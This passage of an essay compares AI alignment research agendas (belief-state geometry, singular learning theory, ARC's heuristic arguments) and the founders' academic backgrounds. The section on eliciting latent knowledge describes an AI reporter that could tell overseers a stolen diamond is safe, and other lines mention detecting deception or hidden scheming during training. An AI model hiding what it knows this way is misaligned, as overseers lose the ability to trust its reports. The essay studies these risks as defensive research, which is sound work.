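For the same reason, it is hard to tell how far the result extends. The test processes had three to five hidden states and two or three symbols, whereas a modern language model has a vocabulary of more than 50,000 tokens. The process behind ordinary text would also have far more hidden states than any residual stream has dimensions, so a large model would have to compress its belief states, and the 2024 theory doesn't predict how.

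The experiment also shows that the beliefs are present but not how the network uses them. Shai and colleagues say they did not look for a circuit that performs the Bayesian updates. Accurate prediction also doesn't require a linear representation of the beliefs, since somebody has since set a transformer's weights by hand so that it solves the XOR task perfectly without one. The theory of optimal prediction therefore can't by itself explain why training tends to produce the linear pattern.

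### Follow-up work on belief states

Later work has addressed several of these gaps. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 conference paper that Simplex lists on its site, reports that transformers perform a form of Bayesian updating limited by their architecture. This shifts the focus from whether the network contains the beliefs to how it computes them.

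Simplex also reports, in a job notice titled *Research Scientist*, that transformers naturally split their model of the world into separate parts, which saves an exponential number of dimensions. For example, ten independent processes with three states each have 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint states, so a belief about all of them together requires 59,048 dimensions. Ten separate beliefs require only two dimensions each, or 20 in total. The saving depends on the world having parts that are close to independent, which is more plausible for some kinds of text than for others.

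In a funding proposal on Manifund, Simplex also planned to apply Riechers's earlier theoretical work to in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its prompt. On this view, the model has to infer both which of many processes is generating its input and which state that process is in. Astera says on its *AI safety* page that Simplex is now extending its methods to frontier systems and beginning to connect them with neuroscience. Astera, which also employs Byrnes, funds Simplex, so its account is not independent.

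### The ancestors and score of computational mechanics

The agenda's main source outside alignment is computational mechanics, which supplies the belief states, the update rule and the argument for why prediction requires them. This source closely matches Riechers's doctorate, in which he worked on the same theory with the person who led its development. Computational mechanics also borrows from computer science and information theory, but Riechers learned it as a physicist in a physicist's group.

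The 2024 paper has a departure score of 3. It gets one point for its object of study, because it examines trained networks and uses the ideal observer only as a standard of comparison. It gets another for its treatment of training. The theory starts from the training data and the prediction task, but it describes what a well-trained network should contain, not how training changes the weights. The third point is for the order of theory and experiment, since Shai and colleagues made a prediction and tested it in the same paper.

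The agenda stays closer to MIRI's view of belief than some of MIRI's own researchers did, because its belief states are ordinary probability distributions that follow Bayes' rule. It counts as keeping the utility function only because the paper doesn't discuss a system's goals. Shai told Filan that part of computational mechanics covers systems that interact with their surroundings, but that he and Riechers had not yet applied that part to neural networks. Until they do, the theory offers little on goals, which are central to both Byrnes's work and MIRI's.

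### Do physicists import physics?

Byrnes and Riechers both have doctorates in physics, but only Riechers's agenda developed from physics. Their specialisms seem to matter more than the degree. Riechers had studied the limits of prediction, which bear directly on systems trained to predict, while Byrnes had studied solar cells and lasers, which have no such connection.

Riechers's training determined which theory he could offer, but he did not see a use for it in alignment on his own. He had known computational mechanics and something about neural networks for years before Gietelink Oldenziel persuaded him to combine them.

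Nothing in Byrnes's series depends on a result from physics. Physics may have influenced him less visibly, for example by encouraging him to look for a simple division that covers the whole brain, but people in many fields like simple theories. Wentworth, who has no doctorate, made more use of statistical mechanics than Byrnes did.

The scores of 4 and 3 are too close to separate the two agendas, but both are higher than those of the three agendas from MIRI's circle and from Wentworth. Physics probably doesn't explain this, because the two men departed from MIRI on different points. Both are interested in how training shapes a system, and both wrote after deep learning had become the main way to build AI. Their ties to the rationalist community don't seem to have kept them from departing from MIRI. Byrnes publishes on LessWrong, and Shai met Gietelink Oldenziel at a rationality event.

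Shai's training helps explain how the founders tested their theory. He told Filan that to study an ability such as abstraction, neuroscientists look for the simplest task that involves it, train a rat on the task, and examine the rat's brain as it performs. The 2024 experiment follows the same steps with a small transformer in place of the rat. Shai also taught Riechers the details of how transformers work. But machine learning researchers also use simple tasks and linear readouts, so one can't attribute the method to neuroscience alone. None of the paper's definitions or theorems comes from neuroscience, and Shai says computational mechanics corrected his belief as a neuroscientist that a brain with a good model of how the world generates events has little further work to do in predicting them.

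## Singular learning theory: a pure mathematician and a physicist

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who persuaded Riechers to apply computational mechanics to neural networks, also contacted the mathematician Daniel Murfet about singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics. Murfet at first told him, much as Riechers had, that the theory was no use for alignment, but later changed his mind. Murfet then started an agenda based on the theory with Gietelink Oldenziel and two people trained in physics, Jesse Hoogland and Stan van Wingerden.

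### How the theory reached alignment

Murfet received his doctorate in pure mathematics from the Australian National University in 2008, with a thesis on Grothendieck duality (Mathematics Genealogy Project, *Daniel Murfet*). In *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (Filan, 2024), he described himself as an algebraic geometer by training. Algebraic geometry is the study of the shapes that polynomial equations define. He later worked on mathematical logic and the mathematics of string theory.

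The success of the Go program AlphaGo and an early study of how networks improve with scale convinced Murfet that deep learning might have real scientific content. He looked for a way to study it with the mathematics he knew, and opened *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* by the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. He thought geometry couldn't possibly be useful for statistics, so he put the book away, but he came back to it later.

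Murfet was working through singular learning theory in Melbourne with a few students when Gietelink Oldenziel wrote to him. The parts of the alignment literature that made sense to Murfet were Kosoy's and Garrabrant's, which seemed far from statistics. Further reading changed his mind about the theory's relevance to alignment. He had also begun to doubt that slow, fundamental mathematics was worth his time if machines would soon do it for a few cents.

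Hoogland and van Wingerden both have master's degrees in theoretical physics from the University of Amsterdam, according to the announcement of their research organisation, Timaeus. The announcement describes Gietelink Oldenziel as a doctoral student at University College London with a background in mathematics. Hoogland had been writing on LessWrong about applying the theory to alignment, and *Jesse Hoogland on Developmental Interpretability* credits him with organising a workshop on it in Berkeley in the summer of 2023.

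That meeting produced the founding text, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel, Murfet and van Wingerden, 2023), which set out the agenda on 12 July 2023. All four except Murfet signed *Announcing Timaeus* (van Wingerden, Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) that October.

Accounts differ on Murfet's role in founding Timaeus. The podcast episode *Embryology of AI*, from Cognitive Revolution, introduces Hoogland and Murfet as the founders. The original announcement doesn't include Murfet in the core team but credits him with establishing the agenda. In an interview with Filan (2024), *Jesse Hoogland on Singular Learning Theory*, Hoogland gave Murfet the same credit and said that Murfet and his students worked mainly on the theory, while Timaeus ran experiments and tried to scale the methods up. Murfet writes in MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)* that he left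 his university for Timaeus in early 2025. He became its director of research.

### Why the usual statistics fail

A tiny network could multiply its input x by one weight, a, and then by another, b, to give the output a × b × x. The weights 2 and 3 give the same output as 1 and 6, so nobody could tell from the network's behaviour which pair it uses.

Much of classical statistics assumes that this can't happen. It requires every setting of the parameters to make different predictions, and every small change in the parameters to change the predictions. Under these conditions, as a Bayesian sees more data, their probability forms a narrower and narrower bell curve around the best setting. Models that meet the conditions are called regular, and all others, including neural networks, are called singular. In the tiny network, a curve of settings fits the data equally well, so there is no single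 best setting for the probability to concentrate around.

Murfet agrees that rescaling alone would be a dull technicality, since one could treat equivalent settings as the same. The theory is interesting because some solutions leave the weights freer to change than others do. Suppose the right output is always 0. The tiny network can achieve this with a = 0 and any b, or with b = 0 and any a, so the solutions form two crossing lines. At most points on the lines, only one weight can change without changing the output. Where the lines cross, either weight can change, but not both at once. The crossing is a singularity, and the theory is named after such points.

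### The learning coefficient and the free energy formula

Watanabe measures this freedom with the learning coefficient, written λ. The version for a single solution is the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define by volume. One starts at a minimum of the loss, the network's average error, and asks how much of the space nearby has a loss within some small tolerance ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, the volume shrinks in proportion to a power of it:

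V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

The exponent λ is the coefficient and c is a constant. Some singularities add a logarithmic factor. A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly, so there are many nearly perfect settings close to the solution.

If a model has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/2), so λ is one half. If the loss is w⁴, the limits are −ε^(1/4) and ε^(1/4), so λ is one quarter.

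| Loss near the minimum | Weights with a loss below 0.0001 | Length of that range | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| w² | −0.01 to 0.01 | 0.02 | 1/2 |
| w⁴ | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.2 | 1/4 |

In a regular model with d parameters, λ is d/2. One can therefore think of 2λ as the number of parameters a solution really uses, although in a singular model this number needn't be whole.

The free energy formula shows why this matters for learning. For a region of settings around a solution, after n examples, it says that

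F ≈ n × L + λ × log n

L is the loss at the solution and log is the natural logarithm. The region's posterior probability is proportional to e^(−F), so the region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term is lower for more accurate solutions, and the second is higher for more complex ones.

If the two minima in the table have the same loss, they differ only in the second term. With 10,000 examples, the difference is 1/4 × log 10,000, or about 2.3, which makes the flatter minimum roughly ten times as probable as the sharper one.

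Now suppose the sharper minimum has a loss that is lower by 0.001. After 1,000 examples, the lower loss reduces its free energy by 1 unit, but its extra complexity adds about 1.7, so the flatter minimum is still about twice as probable. After 10,000 examples, the reduction is 10 units and the addition is only 2.3, so the sharper minimum is more than 2,000 times as probable. The two are equally probable at about 1,900 examples, and around that point a Bayesian learner moves fairly abruptly from the flatter minimum to the sharper one. In Watanabe's theory, this jump is a phase transition. A regular model has no equivalent, because its bell curve only gets narrower.

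The same coefficient also affects how well a Bayesian learner predicts new data. The learner's expected error exceeds the lowest possible error by about λ/n, so of two equally accurate solutions, the one with the smaller λ generalises better.

### Estimating the coefficient in a real network

Nobody can measure the volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Lau and colleagues instead start from the trained weights, add small random changes that favour low loss, and see how much the loss rises on average. Their estimate is

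λ ≈ (n / log n) × (average loss nearby − loss at the trained weights)

Murfet had expected this to fail, because sampling from a large network's probability distribution is notoriously hard. But the method gave accurate estimates for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. These networks only multiply matrices, and the mathematician Miki Aoyagi had already calculated their true coefficients. Lau and colleagues also trained image classifiers with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum, changes that practitioners know can improve results. The estimated coefficient fell and accuracy on new images rose, as one would hope if the coefficient measures useful simplicity.

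For ordinary language models, nobody knows the true values. Murfet thinks the estimates are probably wrong in absolute terms and puts more trust in how they change during training. The estimates are also slow to compute, because the usual estimator needs many passes through the data. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) proposes a related measure of volume that needs only a few samples.

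### Looking for stages in training

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts of a trained network do. In the founding text, Hoogland and colleagues proposed studying the network during training. They expected much of its internal structure to appear in phase transitions, so researchers could understand the final network one transition at a time. They called this developmental interpretability, after developmental biology, which explains an organism by tracing how it grows from an embryo.

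For alignment, they hoped to detect when a network's structure changes and which weights are involved, so that researchers would know when and where to apply other tools. Ideally, developers could stop a training run when a capacity for deception began to form.

The founders also listed ways the plan could fail. Transitions might account for only a small part of what a network learns, or happen too often for anyone to sort through. Each might involve most of the network, or the resulting structures might be too isolated to provide an understanding of the whole. The founders gave themselves six months to check on known examples whether the idea was viable.

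The main test so far is *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a language model with two layers and about three million parameters on a collection of ordinary text. At many points during training, they estimated the local learning coefficient and plotted it as a curve. Wherever the curve briefly levelled off, they marked the boundary of a stage, which gave five stages. Only then did they compare the stages with separate measurements of the model's behaviour and internal parts. They matched the first four to recognisable changes:

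1. The model learned which token tends to follow which.
2. It began to use the position of tokens and learned common longer phrases.
3. Some attention heads (the parts that move information between tokens) began to look back at the previous token.
4. Other heads became induction heads, which find an earlier appearance of the current token and predict that whatever followed it then will follow again. The model could now learn from patterns in its own input.

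They repeated the procedure with a model of about 50,000 parameters that learns to fit straight-line relationships from examples in its input. It first learned to give the best answer possible without the examples, then learned to use them, and later specialised in the kind of problem it had trained on. Other training runs produced similar stages. Standard measures of the loss's curvature didn't show clear boundaries between the stages in this model.

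These results are better evidence that the coefficient, λ, is a useful measure than that the theory behind it is correct. In the simplest version of Watanabe's account, a learner moves to solutions with a lower loss and a higher λ. But the estimated λ fell during some stages, and Hoogland, Wang and colleagues can say only that smaller terms in the formula may also matter. They also applied the estimator throughout training, although λ is defined only at a minimum. They describe their evidence for a fundamental link as preliminary.

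Later work estimates the coefficient for one part of a network at a time. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) followed individual attention heads while holding all the other weights fixed. Hoogland told Filan that different types of head had distinct curves, and that heads which had memorised more phrases had higher coefficients. Two induction heads that looked alike when measured on general text differed when measured on computer code, and one turned out to specialise in punctuation and syntax. The method also helped the researchers find a previously unknown circuit that matches nested brackets and quotation marks, though they had to disable parts of the network to confirm it.

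### From training data to alignment

The case for the theory's relevance to alignment now relies more on training data than on phase transitions. Murfet explained it to Filan in 2024, starting from an argument by Nate Soares of MIRI that a system's capabilities will carry over to new situations better than its alignment will.

Murfet's version starts from the observation that different networks often learn similar structures from the same data, so the data probably determines much of what forms inside them. Some patterns in data, such as arithmetic, are deep, meaning that they explain a great many examples. The most common alignment methods add examples of good behaviour to the data or reward good behaviour, and the patterns they add may be much shallower. If circumstances change after training, the network may lose the shallow patterns that made it safe while keeping the deep ones that make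 it capable. Developers would therefore need to know how patterns in the data become structures in the network, and which structures are fragile.

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk published by FAR.AI, Hoogland presents alignment as the problem of choosing the right training data. He hopes that developers will one day design a system's values the way materials scientists design a substance with chosen properties. Murfet was more cautious in 2024, calling his own account a motivating story that did not yet have much support.

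In its own review of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had confirmed key predictions of singular learning theory and applied its methods to models with billions of parameters. The research community's website, Developmental Interpretability, lists three papers from January 2026. Wang and Murfet's *Patterning* describes patterning as the dual, or mirror image, of interpretability. Gordon and colleagues study language models with a method adapted from spectroscopy, which infers what a physical system is made of from its response to disturbances. Elliott and colleagues study reinforcement learning, using regret in place of loss.

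### Bayesian learning and gradient descent

The free energy formula describes an ideal Bayesian who considers every possible setting of the weights at once. A real network has one setting at a time, which developers adjust by stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly changing the weights a little to reduce the error on a small batch of examples. Watanabe's theorems don't show that this process will make the same jumps. Kosoy raised the problem in her review of the founding text, where she also called developmental interpretability one of the most interesting alignment agendas. She thinks the theory still lacks a link to gradient descent or some other practical algorithm, and an account of what makes neural networks different from other singular models.

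The founders had already admitted that the relationship between Bayesian learning and gradient descent was unclear. They replied that both depend on the shape of the loss, so the same features of that shape should affect both. In 2023, Chen, Murfet and colleagues found some evidence for this in very small networks, where both kinds of learning switched suddenly between ways of encoding data.

Murfet's other reply is that the coefficient makes sense without the Bayesian theory. It measures how quickly the loss rises when one disturbs the weights, and if it keeps revealing real structure, people will use it whether or not anyone proves the theory's connection to gradient descent. This is a good defence of the measurement, but it gives up the formula's predictions of which solution a learner will prefer and when it will switch. Without that connection, researchers can use the coefficient to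 notice a change in a network but have no theoretical reason to expect one.

Another difficulty is that a large language model's error usually falls smoothly during training. Murfet suggests that such a model learns many things at once, so steady progress in some parts hides sudden changes in others. His group therefore began to measure parts of the network separately. He told Filan in 2024 that nobody yet knew whether phase transitions mattered in very large models.

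### How direct is the link to alignment?

Detecting that a network has changed doesn't show whether the change is dangerous. One reader of the Timaeus announcement complained that a detector might be "firing all the time" and would be of little use unless researchers could interpret what it found. The team replied that researchers wouldn't be overwhelmed, because large transitions are the easiest to see and small ones need finer tools. But they recognised that the transitions relevant to alignment might all be small and require too many resources to find.

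Wentworth thought the founders had undersold their case, because sudden changes in a network are the most important thing to detect for safety. People can see where a slowly changing network is heading and have time to respond, but a sudden change removes that warning. Kosoy would have emphasised generalisation more, because an aligned system has to behave well in situations its training didn't cover.

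The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Learning Theory* lists two open problems, whether local learning coefficients can predict when a model's capabilities or honesty will change and whether related methods can show what change in the data would produce a desired change in behaviour. The link to alignment is plausible but still indirect, because researchers must first learn to connect these measurements to particular kinds of behaviour.

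### Which founder brought which ideas

| Field | Contribution | How it reached the agenda |
|---|---|---|
| Algebraic geometry | The mathematics behind λ | Watanabe's theory, through Murfet |
| Statistical physics | Free energy and phase transitions | Mostly through Watanabe's theory |
| Developmental biology | The idea of explaining a network by how it forms | Murfet's analogy |
| Mathematical logic | A comparison between a network's history and the construction of a program | Probably Murfet |

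Algebraic geometry is essential to the theory. To find λ near a complicated singularity, one uses resolution of singularities, a technique that changes the variables until the loss becomes a simple product of powers. If that product is w₁² × w₂⁴, for example, λ is one quarter. Murfet's training clearly matches the theory, and it gave him both the ability to read the book and a reason to want to. But he took up Watanabe's theory years after his doctorate, whereas Riechers learned computational mechanics during his.

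Free energy was already part of Watanabe's theory, and Murfet had worked on mathematical physics, so the physics need not have come from Hoogland. Hoogland's documented contributions are explaining the theory, organising people around it and running experiments. Statistical physics still counts as a match because the rule requires only one founder to have the relevant training, but the match is weak evidence of what a physics degree contributed.

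Some of the borrowed physics also fits poorly. Hoogland and colleagues hoped that different networks would develop in similar ways because very different materials behave alike near a second-order phase transition, where a system changes continuously. But the team later explained under the Timaeus announcement that the Bayesian jumps are first-order transitions, which are abrupt changes like water boiling. The argument from physics therefore doesn't apply to them.

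None of the founders trained in biology. Developmental biology provided a name and a way of organising the research, but the founding text takes no definition or theorem from it, so it doesn't count as an outside ancestor. Logic doesn't count as one either. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge a debt to René Thom, a mathematician who tried to explain biological form through the geometry of sudden changes, which may be why the biological analogy appealed to a geometer.

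The labels partly depend on the audience. Apart Research ran a hackathon with Timaeus to bring physicists into AI safety, and its suggested projects included detecting phase transitions with singular learning theory. Most of this mathematics could also suit an event for geometers or statisticians.

### How far the agenda departs from agent foundations

The founding text has a departure score of 4. It gets one point for studying networks instead of an idealised agent, and two for dropping the idea that theorists can ignore training, since training is its whole subject. It gets the last point for planning theory and experiment together, starting with tests on known examples.

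The agenda keeps the other two commitments mainly by default. Hoogland and colleagues want to prevent misaligned values but don't propose a replacement for the utility function. Their theory of learning uses ordinary Bayesian probability, but applies it to settings of a network's weights rather than to what the network believes about the world. A reader who thinks the founders explain networks only through their internal structure, without ascribing beliefs to them, could add two points.

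Murfet and Garrabrant both have doctorates in pure mathematics, but Murfet's agenda scores 4 and Garrabrant's finite factored sets score 0, so mathematical training doesn't seem enough to keep a founder close to MIRI's programme. Murfet found the work of Garrabrant and Kosoy easier to follow than the rest of the alignment literature, but chose to work on something else. This supports the earlier conclusion that MIRI, more than mathematics, explains why Garrabrant's and Kosoy's agendas kept so much of agent foundations.

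The comparison is limited because Murfet had co-founders trained in physics and came to alignment in 2023, when there were far more capable networks to study than in 2021. He was already trying to understand deep learning before he took an interest in alignment, which gave him a reason unrelated to his degree or MIRI to begin with trained networks.

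## Heuristic arguments: a theoretical computer scientist

Paul Christiano started the heuristic arguments agenda at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded in 2021. He is the hardest of the founders to classify. Murfet came to alignment from a university and Garrabrant from MIRI, while Christiano had links to both and to an AI company.

### Three possible backgrounds

Christiano has a doctorate in computer science from the University of California, Berkeley, and a first degree in mathematics from MIT, according to NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024). The US government published this biography when he was head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. METR, which tests AI models and began as part of ARC, adds in *Paul Christiano* that he belonged to Berkeley's theory group. Theoretical computer scientists study which problems a computer can solve and what computing resources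 that takes.

He also wrote papers with MIRI researchers in 2013 and 2014, including one on a logic that assigns probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and another on programs that cooperate after reading each other's code. He later ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, where he led research on training AI systems from people's judgements of the systems' behaviour.

Christiano could therefore count as a theoretical computer scientist by degree, a member of MIRI's circle by his early co-authors, or a machine learning researcher by employment. The rule for formal training classifies him by degree, but the field of that degree is also open to argument. His first-person MATS profile, *Paul Christiano*, gives the field of his doctorate as statistical learning theory, which lies between computer science and machine learning.

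### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021, Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu introduced the problem that led to the agenda in the Alignment Research Center's first technical report. They called the problem eliciting latent knowledge. In their example, an AI protects a diamond by operating a vault full of traps and cameras. If a thief steals the diamond and feeds the cameras a fake picture, people watching the screen will think the diamond is safe. The AI may have predicted the theft, so people would like to ask it what happened.

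To get an answer, they could train a "reporter" that reads the AI's internal state and replies to questions. They can reward it only in cases where they know the right answer themselves. Two very different reporters would do equally well in those cases:

| What happened | Reporter that translates what the AI knows | Reporter that predicts what a person would believe |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and visible | Safe | Safe |
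| The diamond is visibly gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief took it and faked the picture | Gone | Safe |

*Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the two reporters as different maps from the AI's model of the world to a person's. The direct translator carries over the hidden facts. The human simulator carries over only the observations, then works out what a person would conclude from them. Training can't distinguish between the two because nobody can label the third row.

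ARC would propose a training strategy and then look for a plausible way the AI could work internally that would make the strategy fail. If the researchers found one, they started over. For example, people could detect more tampering if other AI systems helped them label the answers. But the reporter could then simulate these better-informed people, and a sufficiently subtle theft would still fool them. One reason to expect such thefts, given in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, is that training may produce kinds of understanding that people can't reach by scientific inquiry with similar computing resources.

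Another strategy, from Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, rewards reporters that are sensitive to what is really happening. It compares two worlds with identical footage, one where the diamond is safe and one where it has been stolen. A human simulator answers the same way in both, so this strategy would penalise it. However, a reporter could be sensitive without being honest, by letting some irrelevant hidden detail change its answers while still not revealing the theft.

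Theoretical computer scientists similarly judge an algorithm by how it performs on its worst input, so the method suits Christiano's training. The method is also very strict, since a strategy might work on every AI that anyone builds and still fail on one that ARC can imagine.

### Guess first, correct later

ARC's main approach to the problem has been to formalise a kind of reasoning that is weaker than proof. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, introduced it with an example from number theory. Twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. A random number below N is prime with a probability of about 1/log N. It is extremely hard to calculate how often x and x + 2 are both prime, so one starts by treating the two events as independent and multiplying:

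number of pairs below N ≈ N / (log N)²

For N = 1,000,000, log N is about 13.8 and the estimate is about 5,200. The true count is 8,169.

Noticing that x and x + 2 are either both odd or both even doubles the estimate, because two unrelated numbers are both odd a quarter of the time, while these two are both odd half the time. Accounting for multiples of 3 then lowers the estimate by a quarter, because two unrelated numbers both avoid being multiples of 3 with probability 4/9, while x and x + 2 do so with probability 1/3. Accounting for multiples of 5 lowers it by a further sixteenth. Together, the corrections for all primes multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, giving 6,900.

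This is still too low, because 1/log N is the density of primes near one million, and primes are more common among smaller numbers. The Hardy-Littlewood formula allows for this by adding up the density along the whole range:

number of pairs below N ≈ 1.32 × ∫ dt / (log t)², from t = 2 to N

It gives about 8,250, which is 1% too high. Nobody has proved the formula, or even that there are infinitely many twin primes.

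Christiano and colleagues distinguish two ways such an estimate can be wrong. A short stretch of numbers may contain unusually many pairs by chance, or somebody may notice a connection that changes the whole calculation. For example, the same first step predicts infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by one, but one number in each pair must be even, so the only such pair is 2 and 3. Christiano and colleagues call arguments open to this second kind of revision defeasible.

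The method also works outside number theory. Fifteen billiard balls on a table have 60 position and velocity coordinates in total, and the distribution over all 60 soon becomes too complicated to follow. If one treats the balls as independent, a distribution over four numbers is enough, because every ball follows the same distribution.

### From proof verifiers to heuristic estimators

A proof verifier is a program that takes a statement and a proposed proof, and reports whether the proof shows the statement is true, shows it is false, or does neither. Christiano and colleagues want a similar program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a set of arguments and always returns a best guess. It has to accept a set because a later argument can overturn an earlier one.

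In "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu list six properties that a good estimator should have. Its estimate of a constant should be that constant, and its estimate of a sum should be the sum of its estimates. It should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments, and give the same answer if someone repeats or reorders the arguments. It should also treat two quantities as independent until an argument connects them. They knew of no estimator with all six properties.

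The simplest test case for heuristic arguments is estimating how often a Boolean circuit, a network of gates such as AND and OR, outputs 1 on random inputs. For one small circuit with three inputs, treating every gate as independent gives 30/64, or about 47%. This estimate is too high because two of the gates share an input, and the true figure is 25%.

To correct such errors, an estimator can keep track of correlations. For two quantities X and Y with averages E[X] and E[Y],

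E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X, Y)

The covariance, Cov(X, Y), measures how much two quantities X and Y rise and fall together, and the presumption of independence sets it to zero. Cumulants extend covariance to three or more quantities. Christiano and colleagues' best candidate, cumulant propagation, calculates cumulants step by step through a circuit and sets any it doesn't track to zero.

Setting unknown covariances to zero can produce a negative variance, which is impossible because a variance is an average of squares. Suppose five quantities in a row each have a variance of 1, neighbours have a covariance of 0.9, and nobody has calculated the other covariances. If those are set to zero, the variance of the first minus the second plus the third minus the fourth plus the fifth is 5 − 8 × 0.9 = −2.2. Guessing 0.9² for quantities two places apart, 0.9³ for those three apart, and so on gives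 a sensible answer of about 1.1. Christiano and colleagues could repair special cases like this one but had no general rule.

### How the method would apply to neural networks

A neural network is also a circuit, with numbers in place of true and false. An estimator could start with the distribution of inputs and work out the distribution of activations layer by layer, without running the network on any example.

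Heuristic arguments could be used to estimate the risk of rare failures. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), by a visitor with a background in statistical physics, explains why testing isn't enough. Tests might show that a model does something terrible on fewer than one input in a million, but it could still do so if billions of people use it for years. If a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability below 10⁻¹⁰, the risk is below 10⁻³⁰. No feasible number of tests could establish this. The calculation depends on independence, so an overlooked connection between the conditions could make the true risk far higher.

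Christiano and colleagues also hope to use heuristic arguments on the vault problem, by explaining why a network makes a prediction. A model may predict that a smiling face will appear on camera because it expects a smiling person in the room, or because it expects somebody to tamper with the camera. If researchers could explain the prediction in ordinary cases, they might notice when the same prediction had a different cause.

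The estimator would therefore have to reason from the network's structure rather than from samples of its behaviour. A thousand successful tests are good evidence that a circuit usually outputs 1, but they don't explain why. A formal proof could, but Christiano and colleagues doubt that such proofs are realistic for large networks. They also doubt that people will always be able to understand how a network works, so they want arguments that a machine can check.

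### Debts to number theory, computer science and logic

The presumption of independence comes from number theory. Christiano and colleagues credit the mathematician Terence Tao, who described it in a 2012 blog post, and say they propose no change to his rule. Harald Cramér treated the primes as a random set in 1936, and Paul Erdős and Stanislaw Ulam used a similar argument about Fermat's last theorem in 1971. In the thesis *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), Neyman notes that such arguments are common in number theory and theoretical computer science but that few people had tried to formalise their rules.

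The agenda takes its circuits from complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, along with a comparison to interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover convinces a limited verifier. Its estimator is modeled on the verifier in proof theory. Christiano and colleagues also ask whether an estimator could trust itself. Löb's theorem prevents a proof system from trusting itself in any useful way, but they think an estimator might escape this restriction because it can treat the existence of an argument as a reason to believe something rather than a guarantee.

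MIRI's logical induction learns from experience which mathematical patterns hold, so it would rely on the twin-prime argument only after similar arguments had succeeded. Christiano and colleagues want an estimator that recognises a good argument at once.

### Does a general estimator exist?

The most basic objection is that no program may be able to do all this, and Christiano and colleagues give some of the evidence themselves. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and the estimator guesses 0 for their sum. A proof that A is 1 raises the guess to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, so a valid argument has made the estimate worse. With infinitely many terms, someone who chooses which ones to reveal can push the estimate up or down forever.

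Debate doesn't solve the problem. If a third of the terms are 2 and the rest are −1, they average zero. But each time one side reveals a 2 and the other a −1, the estimate rises by 1, so it can grow without limit even when the true sum is finite. Christiano and colleagues reply that such failures seem to affect only badly behaved quantities, and that an estimator can still be reasonable if nobody has selected the arguments to mislead it. They concede that a similar problem with ordinary quantities would call the whole project into question.

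Some facts may have no explanation. Pafnuty Chebyshev noticed in 1853 that primes divided by 4 leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often than a remainder of 1. Mathematicians found a heuristic explanation only decades later. Christiano and colleagues think most well-studied patterns of this kind now have one. This may be because mathematicians choose subjects in which explanations are available, but Christiano and colleagues answer that people would be unlikely to forget an inexplicable pattern because it would attract attention.

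Fermat's last theorem shows how wrong a heuristic estimate can be before someone finds the right argument. For the equation a³ + b³ = c³, the simple heuristic predicts that a solution almost certainly exists, with about three expected among numbers up to a million, but there are none. An algebraic identity shows that one solution would generate others, and further analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one. Taking this into account lowers the estimate from near certainty to zero. An estimate of catastrophic risk could be just as wrong if nobody had found the relevant connection.

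Even if good explanations exist, a computer may be unable to find them. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a search must explain any hidden scheming in a model, even if it doesn't affect the model's performance in training, without wasting effort on countless irrelevant details. A commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC had much clearer and bolder answers in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

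### Competing with sampling

By 2025, ARC had adopted a more concrete target, the matching sampling principle. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, the principle is that researchers should learn at least as much from analysing a model's mechanism as from running it on examples. They can test this on one kind of network at a time, without first finding an estimator that handles every valid argument.

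Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, met the target for a simple kind of network. They took multilayer perceptrons, in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next, gave them random weights, and estimated their average output using a version of cumulant propagation. For a network with n units per layer and a sufficiently small permitted error ε, the costs grow as follows:

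- sampling: n² / ε²
- cumulant propagation: n / ε²

Wu and colleagues prove this for networks of fixed depth whose units apply polynomial functions. In experiments on networks with a more common function, four hidden layers and 256 units per layer, their method beat sampling across a wide range of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage also grew as the event they were estimating became rarer, and the argument about catastrophic risk depends on this.

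This is progress, since the 2022 paper reported no experiments and called cumulant propagation inadequate. But these networks were untrained, and random weights are a favourable case for presuming independence. Training creates connections between a network's parts, and safety researchers need to understand those connections. The method also becomes less accurate in deeper networks.

Christiano leads ARC again as executive director, and ARC lists four other full-time researchers: Jacob Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory, a branch of mathematical logic, and previously worked at OpenAI, according to MATS's *Jacob Hilton*. Winer was a physics postdoc at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 2025. In 2026, Christiano estimated about a 10% chance that ARC would achieve its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete.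 He thinks good explanations of networks very probably exist, but that there is a less than 50% chance that finding them is practical.

### Scoring the agenda under each background

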